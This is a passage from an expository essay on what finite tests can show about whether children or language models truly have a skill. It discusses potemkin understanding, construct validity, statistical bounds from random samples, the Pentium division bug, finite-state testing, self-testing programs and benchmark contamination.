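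Their condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The test would still be valid if models could misunderstand a concept in only some of the ways that people do. It would even be valid for models with faults that no person has, as long as each fault led to a mistake on at least one keystone question. The test fails when a model can have a wrong interpretation that gives the right answer to every keystone question. Suppose we add a fifth procedure to the subtraction example, which works on numbers of up to ten digits but fails on longer ones. It accepts "103 − 45 = 58", so that equation is no longer a keystone set. A tester could restore the guarantee by adding a suitable twelve-digit problem, but only after thinking of that fault.

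If we place no limit on the possible interpretations, the only keystone set is the whole of $\mathcal{X}$, because correct answers on any smaller set are also consistent with a rule like quivision. All finite testing therefore depends on an assumption about what the test-taker might be like. For children, Brown and Burton's catalogue supports that assumption.

### An experiment on defining and using concepts

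Mancoridis and colleagues then looked for potemkin understanding in seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that people who can clearly define a haiku understand what a haiku is. Of the models' 224 definitions, 211 (94.2 percent) were correct.

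Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three tasks:

- Classifying: the model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme, in which the sounds are similar but not identical.
- Generating: it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that included a particular word.
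- Editing: it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The published failure rates are not all on the same scale. A model that guessed in the classification task would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the failure rates on that task to make guessing count as 100 percent. They did not double the rates on the other two tasks. The published rate of 55 percent for classification therefore means that the models got about 28 percent of the questions wrong.

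| Task | Published failure rate | Actual share wrong | Lowest and highest share wrong among the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 55% | About 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1), 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generating | 40% | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5), 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 40% | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5), 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme where it should have. When the researchers asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they did not. They think no person could understand the idea in a way that would produce all three responses.

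The most important objection to "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" is that it did not give its tasks to people. The paper considers the worry that the tasks might be too hard for humans as well, but answers it only with selected examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. Some of the tasks do look hard. In game theory, for example, a model might have to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all the game theory generation tasks, but a student who understood the concepts could also get lost in the arithmetic.

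Another problem with the psychological examples is that their answers are less clear-cut than those in game theory. The researchers took 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41 percent of these classifications wrong, compared with 9 percent in game theory, but some of its mistakes on the posts may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists' majority vote.

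People also memorise definitions they cannot use. Plenty of students can recite that a Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines of iambic pentameter, but cannot write one or even hear the metre. A definition is therefore not a keystone set for people either, and a model that can define a concept but not use it may be failing in the same way these students do. Ryle would not have accepted a definition alone, since his listener also had to give examples, draw consequences and answer questions.

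Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this point. They say we might not believe a student understood the quadratic formula until we had seen the student apply it a few times. They therefore simulated stricter keystones, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions correctly. The stricter keystones helped only modestly. But the standard is demanding, since a student who is right 95 percent of the time would get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

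Another experiment needed no outside judges. The researchers asked nine models to produce an example or a non-example of each concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had written. With the doubling removed, the models' classifications conflicted with their earlier answers about 11 percent of the time. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o but only about 1.5 percent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. This fault may therefore be more common in some models than in others, and is not inevitable in language models.

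The reasoning models did less well in a broader test of consistency. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, then answered them. It then graded those answers, along with versions in which it had been told to insert a subtle error. In one case Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The grades disagreed with the expected ones about 31 percent of the time overall and 33 percent for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues treat each disagreement as a misunderstanding, but some may come from careless slips or failed attempts to insert an error.

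The experiment gives good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof that a model can use a concept. It is weaker evidence that the models misunderstand concepts in ways no human does, because the researchers did not test humans.

### Newer models

The models in that experiment are much weaker than those of late 2026, but later studies have found related gaps between stating something and applying it, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4 percent on the first kind of question and 27.5 percent on the second. On another, no gap exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at a question about how mental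 states change than at identifying them. A tester who used only one of these benchmarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, more carefully separates a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it. The questions in each set require the same knowledge but increasingly demanding uses of it. None of the eight models did better on the most demanding questions than on the intermediate ones. When the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge, all but one of the models scored at least 83.3 percent on the intermediate questions, but scores on the most demanding ones ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 percent. Explaining how to apply the knowledge raised those scores by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points. Students also find applying an idea harder than knowing it, so this pattern alone does not show that the models misunderstand in an unusual way.

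The gap between judging answers and listing them has become smaller in some of the stronger models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether models that can judge if an answer is acceptable can also list all the acceptable answers. With their reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus judged 93 to 96 percent of answers correctly on one type of problem. Opus scored 8 points lower on listing and GPT-5.1 scored 26 points lower, and both had large gaps on computer code. Outside that restricted set-up, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 67.3 to 97.6 percent, and its gap fell to less than one point.

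Stronger models may also have faults that weaker ones lack. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had made subtly false. Standby redundancy, for example, means having a spare component that takes over when the primary one fails. The false version left out any mention of the primary component, so it did not specify which component's failure activates the spare. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning switched on, accepted it. The researchers think the models knew enough to fill in the missing words without noticing they were missing.

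In 78 cases, both these models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. A teacher would not expect the best students to miss mistakes that weaker ones notice. But the researchers note that people would also find some of these changes hard to spot, and human experts are known to overlook missing words in familiar sentences.

Catalogues of children's mistakes have improved too. *MalruleLib* (2026) turns pupils' faulty procedures into programs that generate the wrong answers step by step. It reports that language models are much better at solving mathematics problems than at predicting the answers of a pupil with a particular misconception, even when the prompt describes the misconception. One reason may be that developers train models to correct mistakes, not reproduce them. A model that has read a great deal about children's arithmetic will not necessarily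 make the same errors as children.

### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer can check a typing test against how fast people later type at work, but nobody can check a test of intelligence or anxiety this directly, because there is no independent measurement of either quality.

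Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating a theory of how the quality being tested should relate to other things, and then checking those relations. For long division, a teacher might expect scores to rise after lessons, to correlate with skill at multiplication, and to predict success with word problems. If these predictions hold, the teacher has more reason to trust both the test and the theory. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching how people do the tasks. If many pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score does not show that a pupil is weak at mathematics.

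On this view, testers validate the inferences people draw from a test's scores, not the test itself. A test can therefore support a conclusion about one group but not about another. A word problem about cricket averages may measure division in pupils who know the game, but mostly measure knowledge of cricket in pupils who don't.

Psychologists who compare groups have a more exact requirement, which they call measurement invariance. Let $\theta$ stand for a test-taker's ability, $G$ for the group the test-taker belongs to, and $X_i = 1$ for a correct answer to question $i$. The question measures the same thing in both groups if

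$$P(X_i = 1 \mid \theta, G) = P(X_i = 1 \mid \theta)$$

This means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting the question right, whichever group each belongs to.

Suppose half of a division test consists of plain sums and half of word problems. A boy gets 73 percent of the plain sums right but finds reading difficult and gets only 27 percent of the word problems. A language model gets 50 percent of each. Both score 50 percent overall, though the boy is better at plain division. We can see this difference by comparing the two halves, but only if we can assume that plain sums are a fair measure for both. If the model had an unrelated difficulty with plain sums, such as losing track of which digit belongs in which column, we could not tell from the scores alone.

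In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) apply this argument to language models. They observe that human tests depend on background assumptions about human thought. Their example is tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks. For children, there is other evidence that these tasks measure a distinct ability, since theory of mind appears early in life, is specific to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. Millière and Buckner think we may need comparable evidence before interpreting a model's score the same way. They also recommend studying how models process information, because behaviour alone may not show what produced a score.

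Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, extend the criticism to AI benchmarks in general. They argue that every benchmark score already assumes some theory of what it is to be capable, usually without saying so. The simplest is classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century:

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

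Here $\phi$ is the observed score, $\theta$ is the true score, and $\epsilon$ is a random error that averages to zero and is unrelated to ability. A developer who reports the percentage of questions a model got right relies on this theory.

Jo and Wilson also describe more structured theories, such as cognitive diagnostic models, in which each question requires particular skills. The calculation 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A test-taker who has all the skills may still slip, and one who lacks a skill may still get the answer by guessing or by a shortcut. A tester who uses this kind of theory has to estimate how likely slips are, and how likely correct answers are without the skill. A pupil who always drops zeros has almost no chance of getting 7,368 ÷ 24 right by accident, but an AI model with a different shortcut might get it right every time.

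According to Jo and Wilson, AI systems systematically violate the assumptions that testers make about people. They suggest that a more realistic equation for a model's result on question $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \epsilon_i$$

where $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording, $r(h)$ the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and $g(c)$ the effect of the surrounding text, such as hidden instructions. These effects do not cancel out just because a tester sets more questions. If a model gets 90 percent of divisions right across all natural wordings but only 70 percent in the wording that the benchmark happens to use, two thousand questions in that wording will give a very precise estimate of 70 percent. Most benchmarks have only one wording for each question.

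The contrast with people is less sharp than this suggests. Classical test theory treats human mistakes as random, but Brown and Burton found that many of children's mistakes are systematic. Testing works for children because psychologists and teachers have studied those mistakes and can choose problems that reveal them. Jo and Wilson do not think any one theory is right for all purposes. They ask researchers to state and justify their assumptions, and propose a standard form for doing so.

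### Different tests for different test-takers

A follower of Ryle can accept almost all of this, since Ryle left it to the examiner to decide what variety was judicious. If machines have faults that children do not, a judicious examiner will set them different problems. Pfungst did this with Hans: he kept testing the horse, but he thought about what a horse might be doing and designed a test that would come out differently if he was right. Mancoridis and colleagues also found the failures they report by giving models more tasks.

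This reply is a convincing defence of testing, but it does not justify interpreting a model's score on a human examination as if a human had earned it. A high score on a law examination is evidence that a model can answer similar questions. A law graduate with the same score has probably also learned to notice when a client has left out an important fact, because people who acquire one of these skills usually acquire the other. For a model, someone has to test the second skill separately.

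The reply also depends on examiners being able to learn how models go wrong. Brown and VanLehn's catalogue stabilised after several thousand tests because children make much the same mistakes from one year to the next. But developers release new models every few weeks, and a new training method can remove old faults and introduce others. A catalogue for one model may be out of date before anyone finishes it, although models trained on similar text in similar ways are likely to share some faults.

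Testers can set a model a hundred thousand problems overnight without tiring it, restart it so that earlier questions do not affect later ones, and vary one detail at a time. They can therefore search for faults on a scale that no teacher could attempt with a child. A tester who cannot yet list a model's likely faults can still measure how often it fails on a large random sample of problems, though the result will reveal little about kinds of problem that the sample leaves out.

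## How many tests are needed, and on what assumptions

A random sample is the easiest test to analyse, because the tester does not need to know anything about how the system might go wrong. Suppose that a pupil would get a fraction $p$ of the problems in some large collection wrong. If a tester draws $n$ of them at random, the pupil gets them all right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

A pupil who fails on a fifth of the problems has only about a 1 percent chance of getting twenty right in a row, since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.01. The tester can also work backwards from a perfect score and ask how high the failure rate could be before such a score became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5 percent, the answer is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

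$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound.

| Problems in a row answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Twenty successes are therefore compatible with a pupil who gets nearly one problem in seven wrong. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many problems. One failure in twenty raises the bound to about 22 percent, and a tester who sees one failure needs 473 problems instead of 299 to get it down to 1 percent.

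Doctors use a short version of the formula to bound the risk of side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of $n$ patients has a particular reaction, the upper bound on its probability is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is more than 30. This works because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. The same guide warns that seeing no reactions does not show that a drug never causes them.

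The 95 percent means that, among pupils who would fail on more than 14 percent of the problems, fewer than one in twenty would get a perfect score. It doesn't mean that 95 percent of the pupils with perfect scores fail less often than that, because that share also depends on how many pupils in the class can divide well. If nobody can, all the pupils with perfect scores got them by luck.

A teacher's experience can therefore make twenty problems much more informative than the table shows. Suppose that half the pupils in a school can divide without error, and that the rest have faults that cause wrong answers on at least 30 percent of randomly chosen problems. Fewer than one in 1,200 of the faulty pupils would get all twenty right, so more than 99.9 percent of those with perfect scores can divide. But if the faults cause wrong answers on only 1 percent of problems, 82 percent of the faulty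 pupils would also get perfect scores. A perfect score would then raise the teacher's confidence that a pupil can divide from 50 percent to only 55 percent. Twenty problems is a reasonable number for pupils if those who cannot divide usually get many wrong, but a language model may have a fault that shows up much less often.

### The problems have to come from the right collection

The bound applies only to the collection the tester drew from. If a pupil gets 299 four-digit problems right, the tester cannot use the bound to infer how well the pupil would do on five-digit ones.

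For many benchmarks, it is hard to say what that collection is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the questions that might have been in it. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions were included. NIST, the US standards agency, illustrates this with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger collection. Even the wider margin of error relies on the questions resembling a random sample, whereas benchmark makers usually write or select them.

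The calculation also assumes that the problems are independent. If a tester makes twenty problems by putting different numbers into four word problems, a model may get all five versions of each problem right or all five wrong. In that case the test provides only as much evidence as four independent problems, and the upper bound is 53 percent instead of 14.

Picking the best of many versions can be just as misleading. A system with a 20 percent failure rate has about a 1 percent chance of a perfect score on twenty problems. If a developer tries a hundred equally poor versions, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 69 percent. Anyone who sees only that version's result will greatly overestimate it. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on a new sample of problems.

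A fault in a computer chip shows how much the collection matters. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) reports about one error in every nine billion divisions of random numbers, so a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. That was feasible for a chip. *Undocumented Corner*, a magazine column from the time, reports that the programmer Andreas Kaiser tried about 25 billion random reciprocals on his computer in a day. A language model that took one second per problem would need more than 850 years to answer 27 billion.

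Intel's estimate that an average user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years assumed that users divide random numbers, which they don't. Pratt wrote a program that started with the number 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results, and it encountered a faulty division every few minutes. He also divided whole numbers below 100 after subtracting a millionth from each. About one in every 400 of those divisions had an error of at least one part in a million. The divisors that can produce errors lie just below numbers such as 3, 9 and 15, and doubling or halving a divisor makes no difference, so numbers like 2.999999 are much more likely to produce errors than random ones. Whether the chip appeared almost perfect or unreliable therefore depended on which divisions were tested.

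### What a well-chosen problem adds

A tester who suspects a particular fault can do much better than a random sample. The pupil who drops zeros, for example, answers 21 instead of 201 to 7,236 ÷ 36. If one problem in ten has a zero inside its answer, twenty random problems will miss the fault with probability

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

Even 29 random problems would leave nearly a 5 percent chance of missing the error, whereas the single problem 7,236 ÷ 36 would reveal it.

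This shows how much choosing tests "judiciously", as Ryle put it, can reduce the number needed. The reduction is larger for rarer faults. A fault that affects one problem in a thousand would take 2,995 random problems to find with the same confidence, but still only one chosen problem. If a system drops the zero only half the time, the tester needs a few problems of the same type, and with five would miss the fault about 3 percent of the time.

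A chosen problem is useful only if the tester has thought of the fault. It also does not count towards the sampling bound, because the tester did not draw it at random. A tester who can set twenty problems might choose eight to catch known faults and draw the other twelve at random. If the pupil gets all twenty right, the eight rule out those faults and the twelve give an upper bound of 22 percent on the overall failure rate.

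The Pentium shows why a tester needs both kinds. The chip used a method similar to long division, but looked up each digit of the answer in a built-in table of 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. About one entry in 400 was wrong, yet only one random division in nine billion went wrong, because calculations hardly ever reached those entries. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) proves that a calculation can reach a faulty entry only from the entry directly below it in the table, and may not reach it even from there.

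Edelman says that a test program by the mathematician William Kahan could have caught the fault directly. The program mainly tests numbers near the boundaries between regions of the table, where this method of division is most likely to go wrong. This is a larger version of the missing-zero problem, because Kahan knew where such methods fail.

Pratt draws the opposite lesson. Engineers will not design a test for an entry that they believe no calculation can reach, so random problems have a better chance of finding a mistake there. Intel said that a faulty script had left out the five entries. But *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that an examination of the chip under a microscope found 16 entries missing, 11 of them without effect, and concludes that the designers had made a mathematical mistake in defining the table. If so, tests based on the same mathematics would probably have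 missed the fault too, since a mistaken theory of a system can lead testers to overlook exactly the cases where the system fails.

### How many tests would rule out every fault

Random and chosen problems both leave some possible faults untested. In 1956 Edward Moore studied whether a finite test could rule out every possible fault in machines that read one input at a time, produce an output and move from one internal state to another. The tester can see the inputs and outputs but not the states.

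Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. If the longest series of inputs in the experiment has 1,000 steps, the other machine copies the first one for 1,000 steps and then does something else. This is the machine version of quus, but unlike quus, it needs extra internal states to count the steps before it changes its behaviour. A tester who knows the maximum number of states the machine can have can therefore rule out some of these rivals.

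Long division by 24, for example, takes a machine with 24 states, one for each possible remainder from 0 to 23. To divide 7,488, the machine starts with remainder 0 and reads 7. Because 24 does not go into 7, it writes 0 and keeps 7 as the remainder. It then reads 4, which makes 74, so it writes 3 and keeps 2. After reading the two 8s, it has written 0312. Each step depends only on the current remainder and the next digit, so the machine can divide a number of any length.

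Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, worked out how to test such a machine completely. Chow's aim was to check a software design against its intended behaviour, but the same theorem applies to an unknown machine that is supposed to divide by 24. The tester has to check what the machine does with each of the ten digits in each of the 24 states, which makes 240 cases. In each case the tester

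1. feeds in digits that should bring the machine to the chosen remainder;
2. feeds in the next digit and checks the output;
3. feeds in two more zeros to find out which remainder the machine now has.

For example, to check what happens when the remainder is 16 and the next digit is 8, the tester enters 1, 6, 8, 0, 0. The machine should answer 00700, because 16,800 ÷ 24 = 700. The tester adds the two zeros because a machine can write the right digit but keep the wrong remainder, which shows up only in later digits. Two zeros are enough to tell all 24 remainders apart. For instance, after a remainder of 4 the machine should write 1 and 6, and after 5 it should write 2 and 0.

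None of the 240 problems has more than five digits. If the machine gets them all right and has no more than 24 states, it will divide every number by 24 correctly, however long the number is. In this case, a finite test proves that a system has an open-ended capacity.

The condition about the number of states is essential. Let $n$ be the number of states that the task requires, $m$ the largest number that the machine might have, and $k$ the number of different inputs. The number of tests in Chow's method then grows roughly in proportion to

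$$k^{\,m-n}$$

With ten digits, every additional state the machine might have multiplies the number of problems by about ten.

| Most states the machine might have | Problems needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 24 | 240 |
| 25 | 2,400 |
| 30 | 240 million |
| 48 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

The number of tests grows so fast because extra states can work like a combination lock. A machine might divide correctly until it reads a particular series of digits, and then start making mistakes. A tester who knows nothing about the series has to try every possible series. The last row allows for a machine with one extra bit of memory, which doubles the number of states.

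Chow tried the method by hand on three real designs. One with five states and four inputs took 48 tests, and one with seven states and 18 inputs took about 400. These numbers were manageable because he assumed the correct version had no more states than the design. He did not prove this, and he says the number of states in the correct version has to be estimated by human judgement.

For a large language model, no useful estimate of the number of states is available. What the model does next can depend on all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and in principle the model could react differently to each one. The number of states is finite, but a complete set of tests based on that limit would be far too large to carry out. By contrast, 299 successes on randomly chosen tests give a bound of 1 percent on the failure rate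 however complicated the system is, but they cannot show that it has no faults.

### Checking a program against itself

Knowledge of the task can also replace knowledge of the system. In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test some mathematical programs without knowing any of the correct answers, by checking whether the program's answers are related to each other as correct answers would be.

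Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains the method with a program that finds remainders. Let $P(x)$ be the program's answer for the remainder when $x$ is divided by 24. If the program is right, then for any two whole numbers $x$ and $y$,

$$P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y)$$

with 24 subtracted from the right-hand side if it comes to 24 or more. For example, 1,000 leaves a remainder of 16 and 2,345 leaves 17. These add up to 33, and subtracting 24 gives 9, which is the remainder for 3,345. In the *linearity test*, the tester picks many random pairs of numbers from a large range and counts how often the equation fails. Sums that go past the end of the range start again from the beginning, which makes no difference to the remainders if the length of the range is a multiple of 24.

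A program that always answers 0 would pass the linearity test, since 0 + 0 = 0. A program that multiplies every remainder by five and takes the remainder again would also pass. The tester therefore adds a *neighbour test*, which checks that $P(x+1)$ is one more than $P(x)$, or 0 if $P(x)$ is 23. Both faulty programs fail this test.

The proof that the two tests work together uses the program's errors, the differences between its answers and the right ones. If the program usually passes the linearity test, its errors on two numbers must usually add up to its error on their sum. If it also passes the neighbour test, its errors must usually stay the same from one number to the next. Errors of 3 on most numbers, for example, would not fit the linearity test, because two of them add up to 6 rather than 3. The program can therefore usually pass both tests only if most of its errors are zero.

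Warmbrand gives figures for a related task, multiplying two numbers and finding the remainder when the product is divided by another number. For 95 percent confidence, the tester needs about 5,050 linearity tests and 141 neighbour tests, which together require about 15,400 answers from the program. A program wrong on at most one input in 864 will then pass at least 95 percent of the time, and one wrong on at least one in 16 will fail at least 95 percent of the time. A program with an error rate between these two may pass or fail.

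By comparison, a tester with an answer key would need only 47 random tests, all passed, to rule out a failure rate of one in 16 with the same confidence. Self-testing, however, does not need a trusted answer key. Warmbrand points out that comparing a program with a second program is risky because both may contain the same mistake. Using one language model to mark another's answers carries the same risk, since both may have learned the same errors from similar text.

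Ordinary whole-number division does not quite obey the simple equation. The whole-number parts of 1,000 ÷ 24 and 2,345 ÷ 24 are 41 and 97, which add up to 138, but 3,345 ÷ 24 gives 139. The missing one comes from the remainders, 16 and 17, which together contain another 24. The correct equation for dividing by any number $b$ is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{x+y}{b} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{b} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{y}{b} \right\rfloor + c$$

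where $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ means the whole-number part, and $c$ is 1 if the two remainders add up to $b$ or more and 0 otherwise. The tester therefore has to ask for the remainder as well as the quotient.

This equation can also help correct mistakes. The pupil who drops zeros writes 21 for 7,236 ÷ 36. If someone splits 7,236 into 2,950 and 4,286, the pupil can divide each part by 36 correctly, because neither quotient contains a zero. The results are 81 with 34 left over and 119 with 2 left over. The remainders add up to another 36, so the answer is 81 + 119 + 1 = 201. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's *self-corrector* splits a problem at random many times and takes the most common result. If a program is right on at least four-fifths of random inputs, each split gives the right answer at least three-fifths of the time, so enough repetitions will almost certainly give the right answer to any given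 problem. A system that is right on most cases can therefore be part of a larger system that is right on nearly all of them, but the pupil working alone still gets 7,236 ÷ 36 wrong.

A tester can check the answer to a division problem by multiplying it by the divisor. If a system gives 21 as the answer to 7,236 ÷ 36, the answer is wrong, because 21 times 36 is 756. As long as the multiplication is correct, this check settles whether a given answer is right, but it doesn't show how the system will do on untested problems. To estimate that, the tester still needs a random sample of problems.

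Like sampling, self-testing shows only that a program is right on most numbers in the range tested, so a program could pass on twenty-digit numbers but fail on longer ones. Both methods may also miss rare faults, such as the one that affects only answers with three zeros in a row.

### What would justify these assumptions for a language model

To rely on sampling, the tester has to show that the test problems resemble the ones the model will face. This is easy for long division, because a program can draw numbers of any chosen length at random. It is much harder for giving legal advice or writing software. A developer could take a random sample of real requests, but people change what they ask for as they learn what a system can do, so a bound calculated from last year's requests may not hold for this year's. Researchers at Princeton University ran 14 leading models through more than 500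 benchmark runs, and their preliminary results fit reports that AI agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

The model also has to stay the same. A bound for one version does not automatically apply after an update or with a different hidden instruction. For a self-test, the tester should ask each question in a separate conversation. If a model has already given the remainders for 1,000 and 2,345, it could work out the remainder for 3,345 from those two answers, and all three would be consistent even if the first two were wrong.

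Developers and testers could also investigate how common small faults are by continuing to test models that have passed a short random test and recording how many of them turn out to have rare faults. This record would help them interpret a new model's short test results, as experience with past pupils helps a teacher, at least until training methods changed.

The size of a model's memory limits how many states it can have, but that limit is much too high to be useful for Chow's guarantee. A tester would need to know that the part of the model that does division is simple and that the rest does not interfere with it. Someone who understood the mechanism well enough might be able to show this, and researchers have begun to prove such things from the weights of very small networks. Without such evidence, no sample of six-digit problems, however large, can guarantee success on 35-digit ones.

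Self-testing depends on an equation that all correct answers satisfy. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* say the method works for "certain classes" of functions. Arithmetic has many suitable equations, but nobody knows of one for judging whether an argument is sound or explaining why "a winter's day" would spoil a sonnet. A tester can still check whether a model's answers on such subjects are consistent with one another, but there is no proof that consistent answers are mostly right, since they could all reflect the same mistake.

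## Whether the system has met the problems before

Right answers are weaker evidence of a general capacity if the system already knew them. If a system gets twenty problems right in a row, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 14 percent. But if it could recall ten of the answers, only the other ten count as evidence, and the bound rises to 26 percent. If it could recall all twenty, the test sets no upper bound on how often it fails on new problems. Ryle guarded against this by requiring that the boy had not done the problems before.

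A tester can write long-division problems that are new to the system without seeing its training data. A program can pick a random twenty-digit number and a random ten-digit number to divide it by, and that problem has almost certainly never appeared anywhere. This would not work for four-digit numbers divided by two-digit ones, because a large body of web text could contain a large share of the possible problems.

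Most capacities have no such generator. Someone has to write the questions, and researchers usually publish them so that others can use them.

### Copies, paraphrases and practice

The simplest kind of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. Developers look for copies by searching for long runs of identical words, but this search misses reworded questions. In a 2023 experiment by Shuo Yang and colleagues, a model with only 13 billion parameters scored about as well as GPT-4 after training on paraphrased test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also lists less direct forms of contamination. A developer may train on a dataset that someone else derived from the benchmark, or may test many versions of a model on the same questions and keep the changes that raise the score. This repeated testing gradually fits the model to those questions, even if none of them is in the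 training data.

Practice on the test's format is harder to classify. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, studies training on material like the test, such as multiple-choice questions, but not on the test's own questions. The researchers compared more than fifty open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, and on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Models from after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant material, the newer models' advantage disappeared.

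On another benchmark, HellaSwag, the newer models scored higher than the older ones only when the researchers rewrote its questions as multiple choice. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from practice with a particular kind of question. The newer models could answer the questions, so their scores were not false. The older models' first scores may have been misleading instead, because a little practice brought out an ability that the test had not revealed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them.

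### Chollet on skill and experience

The AI researcher François Chollet had already argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that how well a system does at a fixed task depends partly on what its designers built into it and how much relevant experience it has had. A developer with unlimited training data can get a system to any level of skill at a chosen task, so the score alone is weak evidence of the system's own ability to generalise. For example, a chess program can beat the world champion but be unable to learn draughts.

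Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

where $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the test situations go beyond what the training prepared the system for, $P$ is the relevant knowledge it started with, and $E$ is the relevant information it received from experience. The full measure averages this over many tasks and courses of training. He defined all three quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so the formula tells testers what to take into account but does not give them a number for a real model.

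Suppose two pupils each get 95 percent of new long-division problems right, one after thirty worked examples and the other after three thousand. Ryle's teacher would say that both can divide, and Chollet would say that the first is probably better at learning. If the test problems are new and cover the whole range, extensive practice does not undermine the claim that a system can do long division, but it counts heavily against the further claim that the system would do well at something it has not practised. Examiners can often make that further inference about people, because people have had roughly similar amounts of schooling, but they cannot make it about a language model.

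Chollet also distinguished problems that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developer too. If a teacher has guessed what will be in an examination, the pupil may never have seen the questions, but the teacher has already done some of the work of preparing for them.

### A fresh copy of a familiar test

One way to detect contamination is to write a second version of a benchmark and see whether systems score lower on it. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to the originals in number of steps, size of answers and how hard people found them. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

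Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems than on the old ones, and in several model families, models of nearly every size did worse. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger gaps, as we would expect if they had partly memorised those problems. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. Even the models with the largest gaps solved many problems that could not have been in their training data.

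A drop of this size can come from quite a lot of memorising. If a model remembers the answers to a fraction $c$ of the old problems and gets a fraction $a$ of the others right, its score on the old set is

$$s = c + (1 - c)\,a$$

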